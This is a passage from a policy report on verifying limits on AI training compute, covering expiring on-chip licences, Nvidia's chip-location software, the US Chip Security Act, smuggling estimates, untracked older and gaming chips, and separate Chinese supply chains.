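Expiring licences take a different approach, making a missing chip less useful instead of finding it. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip:

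1. Each block generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The regulator signs a licence that grants a certain amount of use.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the block disables an essential part of the chip's circuitry.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. So many blocks provide redundancy, but Ansari points out that no single tamper-proof boundary protects them. One secure processor in a sealed enclosure would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would have only one target to defeat. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option because those counters were designed for debugging.

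Licences would shrink the production balance, because chips missing for longer than the licence period would no longer work. Suppose owners lose track of 40,000 chips at a steady rate over four years. With 30-day licences, only the 830 or so that went missing in the last 30 days could still be running.

The licence period also limits how much each missing chip can contribute. If each chip stopped working after seven days, the prover would need about 3,200 of them to push the example site's run over the limit, compared with 248 if they worked for all 90 days.

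With short licences, an honest operator's work would stop if the regulator's system failed. A government might also refuse to rely on chips that a rival could switch off. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. None of this is ready yet. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing more research, and cites a finding that no working prototypes exist.

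### What is in place in December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

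Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's correction implies that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, so even if all the GPUs it covers are recent models, Fleet Intelligence covers at most a few percent of the total. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the law takes effect. The department could choose location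 signals or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill doesn't require these audits to be random or unannounced. The objection is reasonable, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand.

The industry disagrees about whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to an interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

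Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that supporters want to add three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it won't create a full production balance, because it covers only exported chips, not those that stay in the United States.

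### How many chips have gone missing?

Estimates of smuggling indicate roughly how large the gap in a production balance would be today. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

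Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, so neither is a strict upper bound. In Epoch AI's count, indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The uncertainty range spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 400 times the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

A single smuggling case can be large enough to matter. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges against the owner of a California technology company over servers that allegedly went to China. Servers worth that much could probably supply at least two clusters of 3,248 H100s. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that the Super Micro indictment involves at least $2.5 billion of servers.

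These cases also show that a manufacturer's sales records don't establish where its chips are. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) cites the Republican majority's summary of a closed-door interview that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave to two House committees on 1 December. According to the summary, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting them. A senior Democrat said Huang, who had earlier denied any diversion, now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In a prepared statement, Huang denied knowing of any diversion by Megaspeed.

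Better chip security could eventually make tracking more reliable, but today's features are probably too weak to stop a determined state. Baker and colleagues note that governments may have to replace insecure chips.

### Chips sold before the scheme began

Old chips will remain useful for years. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years.

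If the world's total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry that covered only new chips would soon cover most of it. Chips sold before the registry began would make up 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But for a fixed limit, the number of these older chips matters more than their share. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in April 2026 remained untraced, they could carry out about 60 runs of 10^25 FLOP at once.

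Governments could include these chips by asking owners to register them and then checking the registrations against manufacturers' sales records. The largest cloud companies could probably account for a big share of the chips fairly quickly. Chips that have changed hands several times would be much harder to trace.

Gaming cards are another source of untracked computing. Yu and colleagues combined A100s with RTX 3090s in their mixed-hardware experiments, so such cards can contribute to training. Shavit's system deliberately excludes consumer devices, and a registry that tracked every gaming PC would be intrusive and expensive.

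But a large number of gaming cards would be difficult to hide. An RTX 3090 has about a fourteenth of an H100's peak speed for this kind of arithmetic, so replacing the 248 extra H100s would take nearly 3,500 cards. At 350 W each, they would draw 1.2 MW, about a third as much as the whole example site. Newer cards are several times faster, so regulators would need to regularly review which products count as AI chips.

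### Few factories or separate supply chains?

The best argument for a production balance is that few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could monitor their output much more easily than search every building in a country. Chipmaking also depends on specialised equipment, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A new advanced factory would be far harder to hide than a few racks of servers.

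But the balance needs the total from every producer, including those that don't want to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. If outsiders misjudged that output by 10%, the error would be 40,000 chips. If those chips performed like the average chip in Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger, they would be equivalent to about 29,000 H100s, enough for almost nine runs of 10^25 FLOP.

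Epoch AI also describes this Chinese supply as prone to defects and fragmented among developers, which makes large training runs harder but not impossible. Defects also make the count less certain, since an outsider may know how many wafers a factory processed but not how many working chips it got from them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts an estimate from outside and expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible one.

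Separate supply chains would defeat a scheme run only by the United States and its allies, at least for tight limits. A treaty that let China and the United States inspect each other's factories might still work, because the verifier could add the two totals. Inspections would have to start before either side had built up a large stock of unrecorded chips, since later inspections could count new production but would have to rely on old records for chips already made.

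Timing may therefore matter as much as technology. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated while the necessary hardware is still years away. If developers started work now and met the estimates Ansari cites, enough chips would not have that hardware until sometime between 2032 and 2035.
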